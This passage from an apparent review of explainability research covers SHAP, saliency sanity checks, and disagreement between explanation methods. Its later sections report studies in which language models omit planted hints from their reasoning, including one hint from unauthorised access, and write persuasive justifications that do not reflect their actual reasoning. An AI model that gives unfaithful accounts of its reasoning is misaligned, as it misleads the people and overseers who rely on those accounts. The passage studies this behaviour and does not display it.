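Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap of 0.4 between the applicant's score and the average. SHAP adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected score. Since the change can depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders:

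φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φ_i is the share of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. v(S) is the expected score of someone about whom one knows only the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders.

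| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Postcode first | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average (SHAP share) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to 0.4, as they must. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so SHAP programs generally estimate the shares. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

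Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the credit has three attractive properties. The shares and the average add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This makes SHAP look less arbitrary than LIME. But the proof takes as given v, the model's score when only some features are known. Most models cannot accept an application with blanks, so someone still has to decide what the score would be if only the applicant's income were known.

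Even when everyone agrees on v, a share does not tell the applicant what would happen if her circumstances changed. With a typical income, her score would fall by 0.3, but SHAP gives income a share of only 0.25 because it assigns half of the joint effect of income and postcode to the postcode. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a refusal letter. It examines a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed, which uses a version of Shapley values to choose the reasons given in such letters.

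In one example, a bank's model adds 4 units to an applicant's risk if she has both a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, but nothing if she has only one of them. Late payments independently add 3 units, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The explanation procedure splits the 4 units equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

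Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If a model adds a single penalty when either or both of two factors are wrong, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that lenders need to use the letter's purpose to justify how they divide joint effects among factors, and that neither the mathematics nor Regulation B determines how to divide them.

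### Choosing what to compare with

SHAP's shares explain how a score differs from a baseline, so they depend on which baseline is chosen. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with others from her own postcode instead of with all applicants. If incomes there are typical, the average score is 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.3 to explain. Everyone in the comparison has the same postcode, so SHAP attributes the whole gap to income. This correctly explains why she scored worse than her neighbours, but if she took it as a full account of the refusal, she would wrongly conclude that her address did not count against her.

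*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar demonstration with artificial data on two groups of people. Drawing the baseline from both groups instead of one moved almost all the credit for the prediction from one feature to another, although the model and the person stayed the same. For refusal letters, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the letter should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

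Correlated features cause a deeper problem, because the explanation can credit a feature that the model never used. Suppose a second model ignores postcode and gives the same applicant a score of 0.9 because of her income. People in her postcode tend to have low incomes, so someone who knew only her postcode would expect a score of 0.7. If v uses this kind of expectation, postcode adds 0.2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is 0.1 and income's is 0.3.

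The alternative is to fill in the unknown features at random, ignoring the known ones. Knowing the postcode then changes nothing, and the explanation attributes the output to income alone.

| Model and comparison | Starting score | Income's share | Postcode's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both features; all applicants | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Uses both features; applicants from the same postcode | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
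| Uses income only; postcode treated as a clue to income | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Uses income only; unknown features filled in at random | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional expectations, but often compute it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to using marginal expectations. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that this shortcut is conceptually right and the definition is wrong, and that attempts to improve SHAP by following the definition more closely made it worse.

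The argument for random filling is convincing if the aim is only to say what determined an output. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that random filling creates cases unlike anything in the data, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The model's scores for these cases may be meaningless, but they still enter the average. The conditional version is also useful because it can reveal that a model's scores depend indirectly on something that is not among its inputs. An investigator looking for discrimination may want to know that, as long as nobody mistakes it for a description of how the model works.

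### Scrambling the network

Images have no simple equivalent of a typical income, and nobody knows in advance what the correct saliency map for a scan is. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore ran a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its saliency maps changed.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages. Another test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. The network reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Both tests compared the saliency maps before and after the change, using rank correlations and measures of visual similarity. A map that stays the same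 after either change cannot explain what the network learned. If the bleeding detector's highlights looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, they would not help the radiologist understand how it recognises a bleed.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the network was randomized. The plain gradient measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM highlights broader regions using one of the network's last layers. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals) and its combination with GradCAM, produced maps that barely changed however much of the network was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that involves no trained model.

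Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave mixed results. When the researchers scrambled the top layers, the correlation between the old and new maps fell almost to zero if the comparison took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the output. But the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible, so a person looking at the map might not have noticed that anything was wrong. A saliency map can therefore look plausible without being faithful to the model, which suggests that a radiologist's approval of a map is poor evidence that it is right.

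Conclusions about particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and it highlighted the relevant object. The tests can identify a method whose maps don't depend on the model in a given setting, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the model somehow, and such a map could still highlight the wrong part of the scan.

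### When methods give different answers

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same output, hoping they will agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found conflicting results. One described a loan refusal that bankruptcy had made more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

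The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a neural network had to classify as high or low risk from seven features. Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods rank the features by importance. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and negative when they tend to run in opposite directions. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for several defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods agreed on the word in fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions.

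LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both divided the photographs into the same sort of patches and fitted a weighted sum, so they may have agreed more because they are built alike than because their results are correct. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001 on the same kind of images.

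Explanation methods measure different things, so their results can differ without any method having failed. Nearly all the data scientists interviewed recognised that the raw numbers were not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most and in which direction. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding. The reasons in a bank's refusal letter might therefore depend on which method its data scientist prefers.

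Counterfactual explanations are not unique either. In a standard 20-feature dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found over 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model held for another model that had reached the same decision about the same person. CK, the woman whose case reached the Court of Justice, could have received any of dozens of true statements about how a change in her data would have altered the result.

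*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them, and letting developers control how much the explanations differ. This may spare developers from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can give the same wrong explanation, so someone would still have to test the explanations against the model.

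### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from a feature's share are not reliable: that a positive share means increasing the feature would raise the score, and that a share of zero means changing it would make no difference. The theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. It is linear if, when the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, each share depends only on that feature's effect.

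A model with income as its only feature shows the problem with completeness. If an applicant scores 0.9 and the average is 0.5, any complete method must attribute the difference of 0.4 to income. It must do so whether a small rise in income would lower her score, as one would hope, or raise it because of an odd bump in the model at that point. The attribution therefore doesn't tell her how a small change in income would affect her score, which is what she wants to know.

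The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses the shares to judge whether a model's score rises or falls with a feature near a particular case. Any rule they adopt will have a worst-case success rate on the rising models and another on the falling ones, and the two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, the total they would get by tossing a coin. The proof takes any two kinds of behaviour near the case and constructs models that behave in those ways but have identical shares. It does so by adjusting the models far from the case, which affects the baseline but not whether the score rises or falls near the case.

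The theorem assumes first that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. This assumption usually holds, since a single training example outside the range is enough. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and the usual attribution methods recover the right answer for them.

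The theorems rule out any guarantee that someone who knows only the SHAP shares, and that the model is fairly flexible, can work out how the model would respond to a change in its input. They do not show that SHAP miscalculates the shares or that all explanations are worthless. Training might in practice produce models for which the inference usually works. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output responded, and checked whether the shares would have predicted the response.

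SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some tables, probably because they examine the model's behaviour near the case instead of comparing it with a distant baseline. No method did well on images. The researchers also proved that the share has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models, even in a very simple family of curves, under a particular choice of baseline.

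These results matter when people base decisions on shares. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's results. A bank makes the same kind of inference when it tells an applicant to work on the feature with the largest share.

A more reliable way to find out how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a specified size over 90% of the time, without false alarms. A developer could do this overnight, but an applicant who has only a letter cannot run the model. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested.

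### Newer tests of faithfulness

Researchers usually measure how faithful an explanation is by altering the features it names and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after removing those features, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others. A good explanation should have a large first drop and a small second one. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who have either a low income or large debts, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only income does well on sufficiency, because low income alone would lead to refusal, but fails on comprehensiveness, because the debts would still lead to refusal without it.

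Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that checks the predicted size of each change, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They restate eight common measures in a single mathematical form and argue that better experiments could not remove the conflict, because it does not come from measurement error. The word "faithful" does not specify how to interpret an explanation. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on them, or that they would have been enough to produce it, and an explanation can be accurate in one sense but not the other.

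The score also depends on how the tester removes features. A tester can black out part of an image, blur it or fill it with a plausible background, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice. Some tests are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that one measure checks only whether the shares add up to the change in output, so methods that guarantee this pass automatically. A vendor could truthfully report a perfect score for SHAP on this measure without showing that the shares went to the right features.

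Tests that intervene on the model give some idea of how large the errors are. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's shares for 116 internal features of a language model with what happened when researchers strengthened or weakened those features. The correlation between a feature's share and the size of its real effect was 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. SHAP's shares had no detectable correlation with the direction of the effect in either version, while the weights of a simple linear classifier had a correlation of 0.41. The SHAP results fit the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, since a method can give some information about which features matter without showing the direction of their effects.

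Together, the newer studies make it hard to accept an unqualified claim that an explanation method is faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance. The model's training must also have prepared it for those changes. If a network was never trained on scans containing a grey square, its response to one may reveal little about how it processes ordinary scans.

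### When the explainer has an interest in the result

Besides the technical difficulties, Bordt and colleagues point out that the people who produce explanations often have reasons to prefer one result over another. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue. The engineer wants the most revealing explanation, while the bank has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

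They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, only many defensible summaries of how it behaves. Whoever produces the summary chooses the method, its settings and the baseline, and also chooses among models of about equal accuracy. In one experiment, a linear model and a random forest (which combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations even when the predictions were the same. A bank can therefore select a convenient explanation without falsifying anything, and an outsider will struggle to show that another choice would have been more correct. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have also shown that explanations can be made to hide a model's reliance on a protected trait.

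Even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, an official examiner must be able to submit cases and see the results. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access no longer needs the bank's explanations and would do better to test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups on data the examiner chooses. Access to the source code and training data would reveal crude manipulation, but it would not settle which explanation is correct, because there is no single correct explanation.

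This is a strong argument against relying on a company's own post-hoc explanations to hold it to account. The claim that they become useless once an examiner has access to the model goes too far, since an odd explanation can still suggest which cases to test. Bordt and colleagues also show how much freedom companies have in producing explanations, but they don't measure how often companies abuse it. A regulator could reduce that freedom by fixing the method and baseline in advance, though the company would still choose the model. American rules instead let lenders choose among methods that can give different reasons for the same decision.

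The line between cooperative and adversarial settings is also blurred. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", because a vendor and its doctors both want a tool that works, but the vendor also wants to sell it. In a demonstration, a map that neatly highlights the bleed will impress a radiologist more than a faithful map that looks absurd. The vendor could therefore mislead doctors without intending to, by choosing the method whose pictures look best. Adebayo and colleagues observe that visual appeal has often guided the design of these methods.

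### Approximations with a measured error

Defenders of post-hoc explanations accept that they are approximations. Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and nobody could read such a description. They ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, and they suggest estimating how closely it matches and showing the user the estimate. Engineers routinely use approximations, but they rely on knowing how large the error may be. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model.

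In the loan example, such an estimate could help the loan officer decide whether to rely on the explanation. LIME's equal-weight explanation missed the model's scores by 0.025, which is small compared with the 0.25 it gave to income, so the officer could safely conclude that income mattered more than postcode for changes of this kind. If the error had been 0.2, the officer should have ignored the explanation. Similarly, a hospital could automatically withhold any saliency map whose measured error was too large, which would at least reduce the number of misleading highlights the radiologist sees.

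An explanation's measured error is a useful check only if it covers the way people use the explanation. LIME's error on an image measures how well its weighted sum predicts the effect of greying out patches. A low error on that test does not show whether the detector would still report a bleed if the bright spot were calcium, which is what a radiologist wants to know. The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. An explanation that compares an applicant with her neighbours can be accurate to three decimal places and still leave out the effect of her address, because they live in the same area.

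Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), in *RAI at KU Leuven*, propose that safety governance include measuring how accurately an explanation method represents the model. They would rate this accuracy, which they call "veracity", separately from how easy the method's explanations are to understand and how much they help in correcting the model. Separate ratings would make it harder for a clear but inaccurate explanation to be mistaken for a good one.

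An explanation that scores poorly on faithfulness might still be useful for some purposes. Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants of attribution methods on models that detect hate speech. Several variants were good at picking out predictions that would have changed if the text had mentioned a different social group, and this ability did not depend on how faithful the variants were by standard measures. An auditor reviewing thousands of predictions can use such variants to find suspicious cases and then check those directly. An applicant who receives a refusal letter has only her own case, and if the letter gives the wrong reasons, she may spend a year improving the wrong thing.

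## Explanations written by language models

A refused applicant would probably rather read a paragraph than a list of SHAP shares. A language model can write one in seconds, the reader needs no training to follow it, and it can mention anything in the applicant's file. But a well-written paragraph can give reasons that played no part in the decision, whereas an attribution method at least computes its output by running the model that made the decision.

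### Before the answer and after it

A language model generates text one piece at a time, each based on all the text before it. If a bank asks the model whether to grant a loan, three kinds of text can accompany the answer.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text the model generates before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to generate long traces. The trace becomes part of the input from which the model produces its answer, so it can affect that answer. If the trace calculates that debts come to 60% of income, for example, the model can use that figure in its decision. A trace is therefore not a post-hoc explanation, though it may still leave out the factors that most affected the answer.

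A summary condenses a model's reasoning trace and may be written by a different model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the traces themselves. A loan officer who reads a summary needs the trace to be faithful and the summary to include the parts that matter to the decision.

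A justification is a post-hoc explanation, written after the answer, so it cannot have influenced the answer. It may not even come from the model that gave the answer. Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 justify exam answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. V3 was given only the question and the answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Its explanations therefore argued for R1's answers and could match R1's reasons only by luck.

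Language models can give plausible but unfaithful justifications because of how they are trained. They learn from human writing, in which lenders justify refusals by debt and income and hardly ever by the order of the documents in the file. A model asked for reasons will tend to produce the ones a person would give, whatever affected its own output. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its responses. The raters cannot see the computation behind a response, so they may favour a convincing false account over an awkward true one. Palod and colleagues suspect that this training makes justifications too persuasive. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, warn that the same text-generating process produces both a model's recommendation and its rationale, so the rationale does not show how the recommendation arose.

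There is more reason to think a reasoning trace is faithful, since the answer partly depends on it. But developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, so the trace must help the model reach them but need not make sense to a reader. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces with no meaningful content. A model may also strongly favour an answer before the trace begins, and the trace may then supply steps that lead to it.

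### Planting a reason

Nobody can simply look up the true reasons for a large model's answer and compare them with its explanation. Researchers get round this by planting a reason themselves:

1. They ask the model a question with a definite answer and record its response.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
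4. They check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the explanation mentions the hint. Except when the model switches answers by chance, the hint must have contributed to the change, so an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For one hint, they gave the model several solved examples and arranged the options so that the correct one was always A. For another, the user suggested an answer. Hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the hinted answers, only one mentioned the hint, and the others argued for the wrong option on its merits.

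Those models were not reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models and found that both usually failed to disclose the hints they were given. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. One kind of hint supplied the answer and stated that it came from unauthorised access to a system, which a supervisor would want to know about. Claude disclosed that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

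A bank's loan file could easily contain something like a hint. Suppose an earlier loan officer who disliked the applicant left a hostile note, and the note makes the model more likely to recommend refusal. The model's reasoning trace leaves out the note and discusses only the applicant's debts and income, which are in the file and slightly worse than average. A second officer who reads the trace will find nothing false in it and no reason to look for the note.

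### Different models and different counts

Later experiments confirm that models leave out hints, but the measured rates vary widely. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), which used four sets of mathematics and logic problems, average disclosure ranged from 5% to 16% for GPT-4o and from 22% to 56% for Gemini 2 Flash. Disclosure was most frequent on two of the mathematics sets, and the paper suggests that complex problems may lead models to cite the hint as justification. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found less disclosure on the harder of their two question sets, so the effect of difficulty on disclosure remains unsettled.

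*Lie to Me* (2026) tested several families of models and found a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, nearly twice Anthropic's average for the same model. The paper calls this a partial replication because the figure lies within the range that Anthropic's researchers reported. That range is so wide that a model's disclosure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the hint and the counting method. The counting method alone can make a large difference. The 74.8% in *Lie to Me* came from using another AI model as a judge, whereas a keyword search found references to the hint in 95.5% of R1's traces and 72.5% of its answers.

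The gap between traces and answers matters to anyone who sees only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured this gap in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open-weight model.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The trace, the answer or both mentioned the hint in about 88% of these cases, while the answer mentioned it in about 33%. When the trace mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. A vendor that hides the traces and shows only the model's closing justification may therefore be withholding the more informative text. A summary of the trace would help only if it kept the mention, which may be one sentence in several pages.

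These figures also come from keyword searches, which cannot distinguish an admission from a passing reference. A model might write "professor" in its trace without admitting that the professor's opinion decided its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own results, which came from automatic pattern matching that nobody checked against human judgement. In the same study, models asked afterwards whether they had noticed the hint said yes in 99.4% of cases. They may have said so simply because they were asked about a hint, so the figure does not prove that they noticed the hints and left them out.

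### Incomplete or unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting the hint does not necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. Any explanation compresses a vast computation into a few paragraphs and must leave things out, so it can omit the hint and still describe other reasoning that the model used. Conversely, an explanation that mentions the hint would pass the test even if the hint made no difference. On this view, hint experiments measure whether a model reports one known influence, and researchers who infer widespread unfaithfulness from them have over-interpreted the results.

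The paper supports this with other measures of faithfulness and with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the hint's effect on the answer passes through the written text. It concludes that a trace can carry part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, a model given a physics problem with a hint towards a wrong answer might write sound working for the right answer and then give the wrong one. Or it might drop a minus sign and reach the wrong answer through algebra that otherwise looks correct. Neither trace mentions the hint, but in the second case the hint acted through the dropped minus sign. A physics teacher checking the working would find that mistake without knowing what caused it.

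This reply works well for problems whose steps someone can check, but less well for the loan decision. A hostile note may lead the model to treat a moderate debt as a serious one without any line of the trace containing a clear error, such as a lost minus sign. The applicant also wants to know what caused the refusal, because she would contest the note. Lack of space does not always explain why a trace omits such an influence. In Anthropic's experiment, the traces that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that disclosed it.

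*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) tests whether measures of a trace's faithfulness are reliable, which suggests that researchers have not yet agreed on how to score it. Until they do, reviewers are safer checking the reasoning in a trace than treating it as a record of why the model answered as it did.

### Eight exam problems

A reviewer might still catch more errors with an unfaithful text than with none, as people did when Guo and colleagues highlighted random words in hotel reviews. Palod and colleagues tested this directly with text written by language models. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer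 from DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw either R1's full trace, a third model's summary of that trace, V3's one-sided justification, or V3's arguments for and against the answer.

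| Text shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The one-sided justification raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but of wrong answers by only 4. The abstract calls traces and justifications "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance of answers whether or not the answers are correct, but the paper's table doesn't support this for traces.

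Subtracting each group's acceptance rate for wrong answers from its rate for right ones gives one measure of how well the group told them apart. The gap is 6 points for the answer alone, 16 for the one-sided justification, 21 for the trace and 21 for the arguments for and against. The abstract presents the arguments for and against as the only text that genuinely improved people's ability to distinguish right from wrong, but the trace did equally well on this measure. Like the arguments for and against, the summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but by smaller amounts.

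Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw only the answer, compared with 43.9% with the one-sided justification, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the arguments for and against. In their introduction, they nonetheless state that traces and justifications significantly increase false trust. They acknowledge the answer-only result in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge.

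They report no significance tests or confidence intervals for these comparisons. Each acceptance rate in the table is based on roughly 100 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two groups' acceptance of wrong answers would be about 14 points. The arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points compared with the answer alone and by 11 compared with the one-sided justification, so chance could explain either difference. Acceptance of right answers rose by 14 and 15 points, just above the margin of 13. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made several judgements and half of the problems were the same for everyone.

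The experiment gives equally weak evidence that one-sided text harms judgement and that two-sided text repairs it. Its clearest result is that none of the texts helped people much in catching errors. Even the best group accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

Accuracy was the same with a trace as with arguments for and against, so if the other differences are real, the choice between them depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Per 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, people given both sides would accept about 36 fewer wrong answers than people given the trace, but would reject about 37 more right ones. Showing both sides would then do less harm if accepting a wrong answer is clearly worse than rejecting a right one. If the model were wrong only one time in ten, showing both sides would do less harm only if accepting a wrong answer were more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right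 one.

### Texts that people found helpful

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the traces. The justifications scored highest even though a different model wrote them without seeing R1's reasoning. A vendor that surveyed users about its explanations would therefore be measuring how plausible users found them.

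Participants' sense that a trace was helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Those who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. Those who found it unhelpful accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. The published figures imply that the answer was wrong in about 56% of the cases with an unhelpful trace and 45% of those with a helpful one. A muddled trace is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and a summary that tidies up the trace may remove that evidence.

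The effect of a text also varied with what the participant already knew. People who said they could solve a problem given more time judged 64% of the answers correctly when they saw both sides and 47% when they saw the answer alone. People who said they immediately knew the solution judged 61.5% correctly with both sides and 80% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but the second result could arise because arguments against a correct answer unsettle people who were right. In one of the paper's examples, R1 has solved an integral correctly, and V3's arguments against the answer list mistakes that somebody might make in such a calculation without identifying any in this one.

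Presenting arguments for and against an answer is only one of several designs meant to counter overreliance. Palod and colleagues also chose people who could not easily check the answers, whereas professionals such as the radiologists who received step-by-step rationales in an experiment described below often can.

### Screening proposals

The most realistic test of written rationales so far took place at MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for projects that tackle social problems. Its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge drew more proposals than the judges could study in depth, so screeners first decided which ones met a minimum standard. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, randomised what the screeners saw (*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 2025). The study covered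 3,002 decisions by 228 people about 48 real proposals. Some people worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

An earlier version of the paper gives more detail. Lane and colleagues counted 72 of the screeners as experts because of their ties to MIT Solve and drew the other 156 from the wider community. Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. The rationale made no difference when the model recommended a pass, or when it recommended a fail on an objective criterion, which the screener could check in the application. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

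The rationales therefore influenced screeners most where screeners had the least to check them against. More encouragingly, mouse tracking showed that screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. Engaging with the text may have helped them notice weak reasons, though screeners who already doubted the recommendation may also have clicked more.

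A panel of four experts set the standard for judging the decisions. In the 2025 conference paper, Lane and colleagues found that both groups with AI advice made better decisions than the group without it, and that the rationales increased compliance but not quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a 2026 version as finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". In both versions, the rationales brought no improvement over the bare recommendation. The versions differ on whether screeners who saw a rationale still did better than screeners with no AI, and so on whether the rationales added nothing or cancelled the benefit of the advice.

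The consultancy Okoone reports that decisions matched the model's recommendation about 75% of the time both among screeners who saw only the recommendation and among those who also saw reasons for it, against 54% among screeners who saw neither. A manager who monitored only how often staff overruled the AI would therefore see almost no difference between the two AI groups. But people given reasons followed more of the recommendations to reject, including mistaken ones, and Wright reports that they turned down substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers describe this as a loss of "productive overrides", cases in which a person rightly goes against the AI.

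In a first screening, rejecting a good proposal is probably worse than passing a weak one, because the weak one will be judged again while the good one is out of the competition. The reverse could be true in fraud detection or quality control, where an explanation that makes people quicker to stop a doubtful payment or part may do more good than harm.

The benchmark in this experiment is expert opinion rather than the projects' outcomes. The conference paper suggests that rationales may have led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential, but the four experts may undervalue such proposals too. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A current model would probably give fewer wrong recommendations and write better arguments for the remaining wrong ones.

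### Explaining a verdict or a doubt

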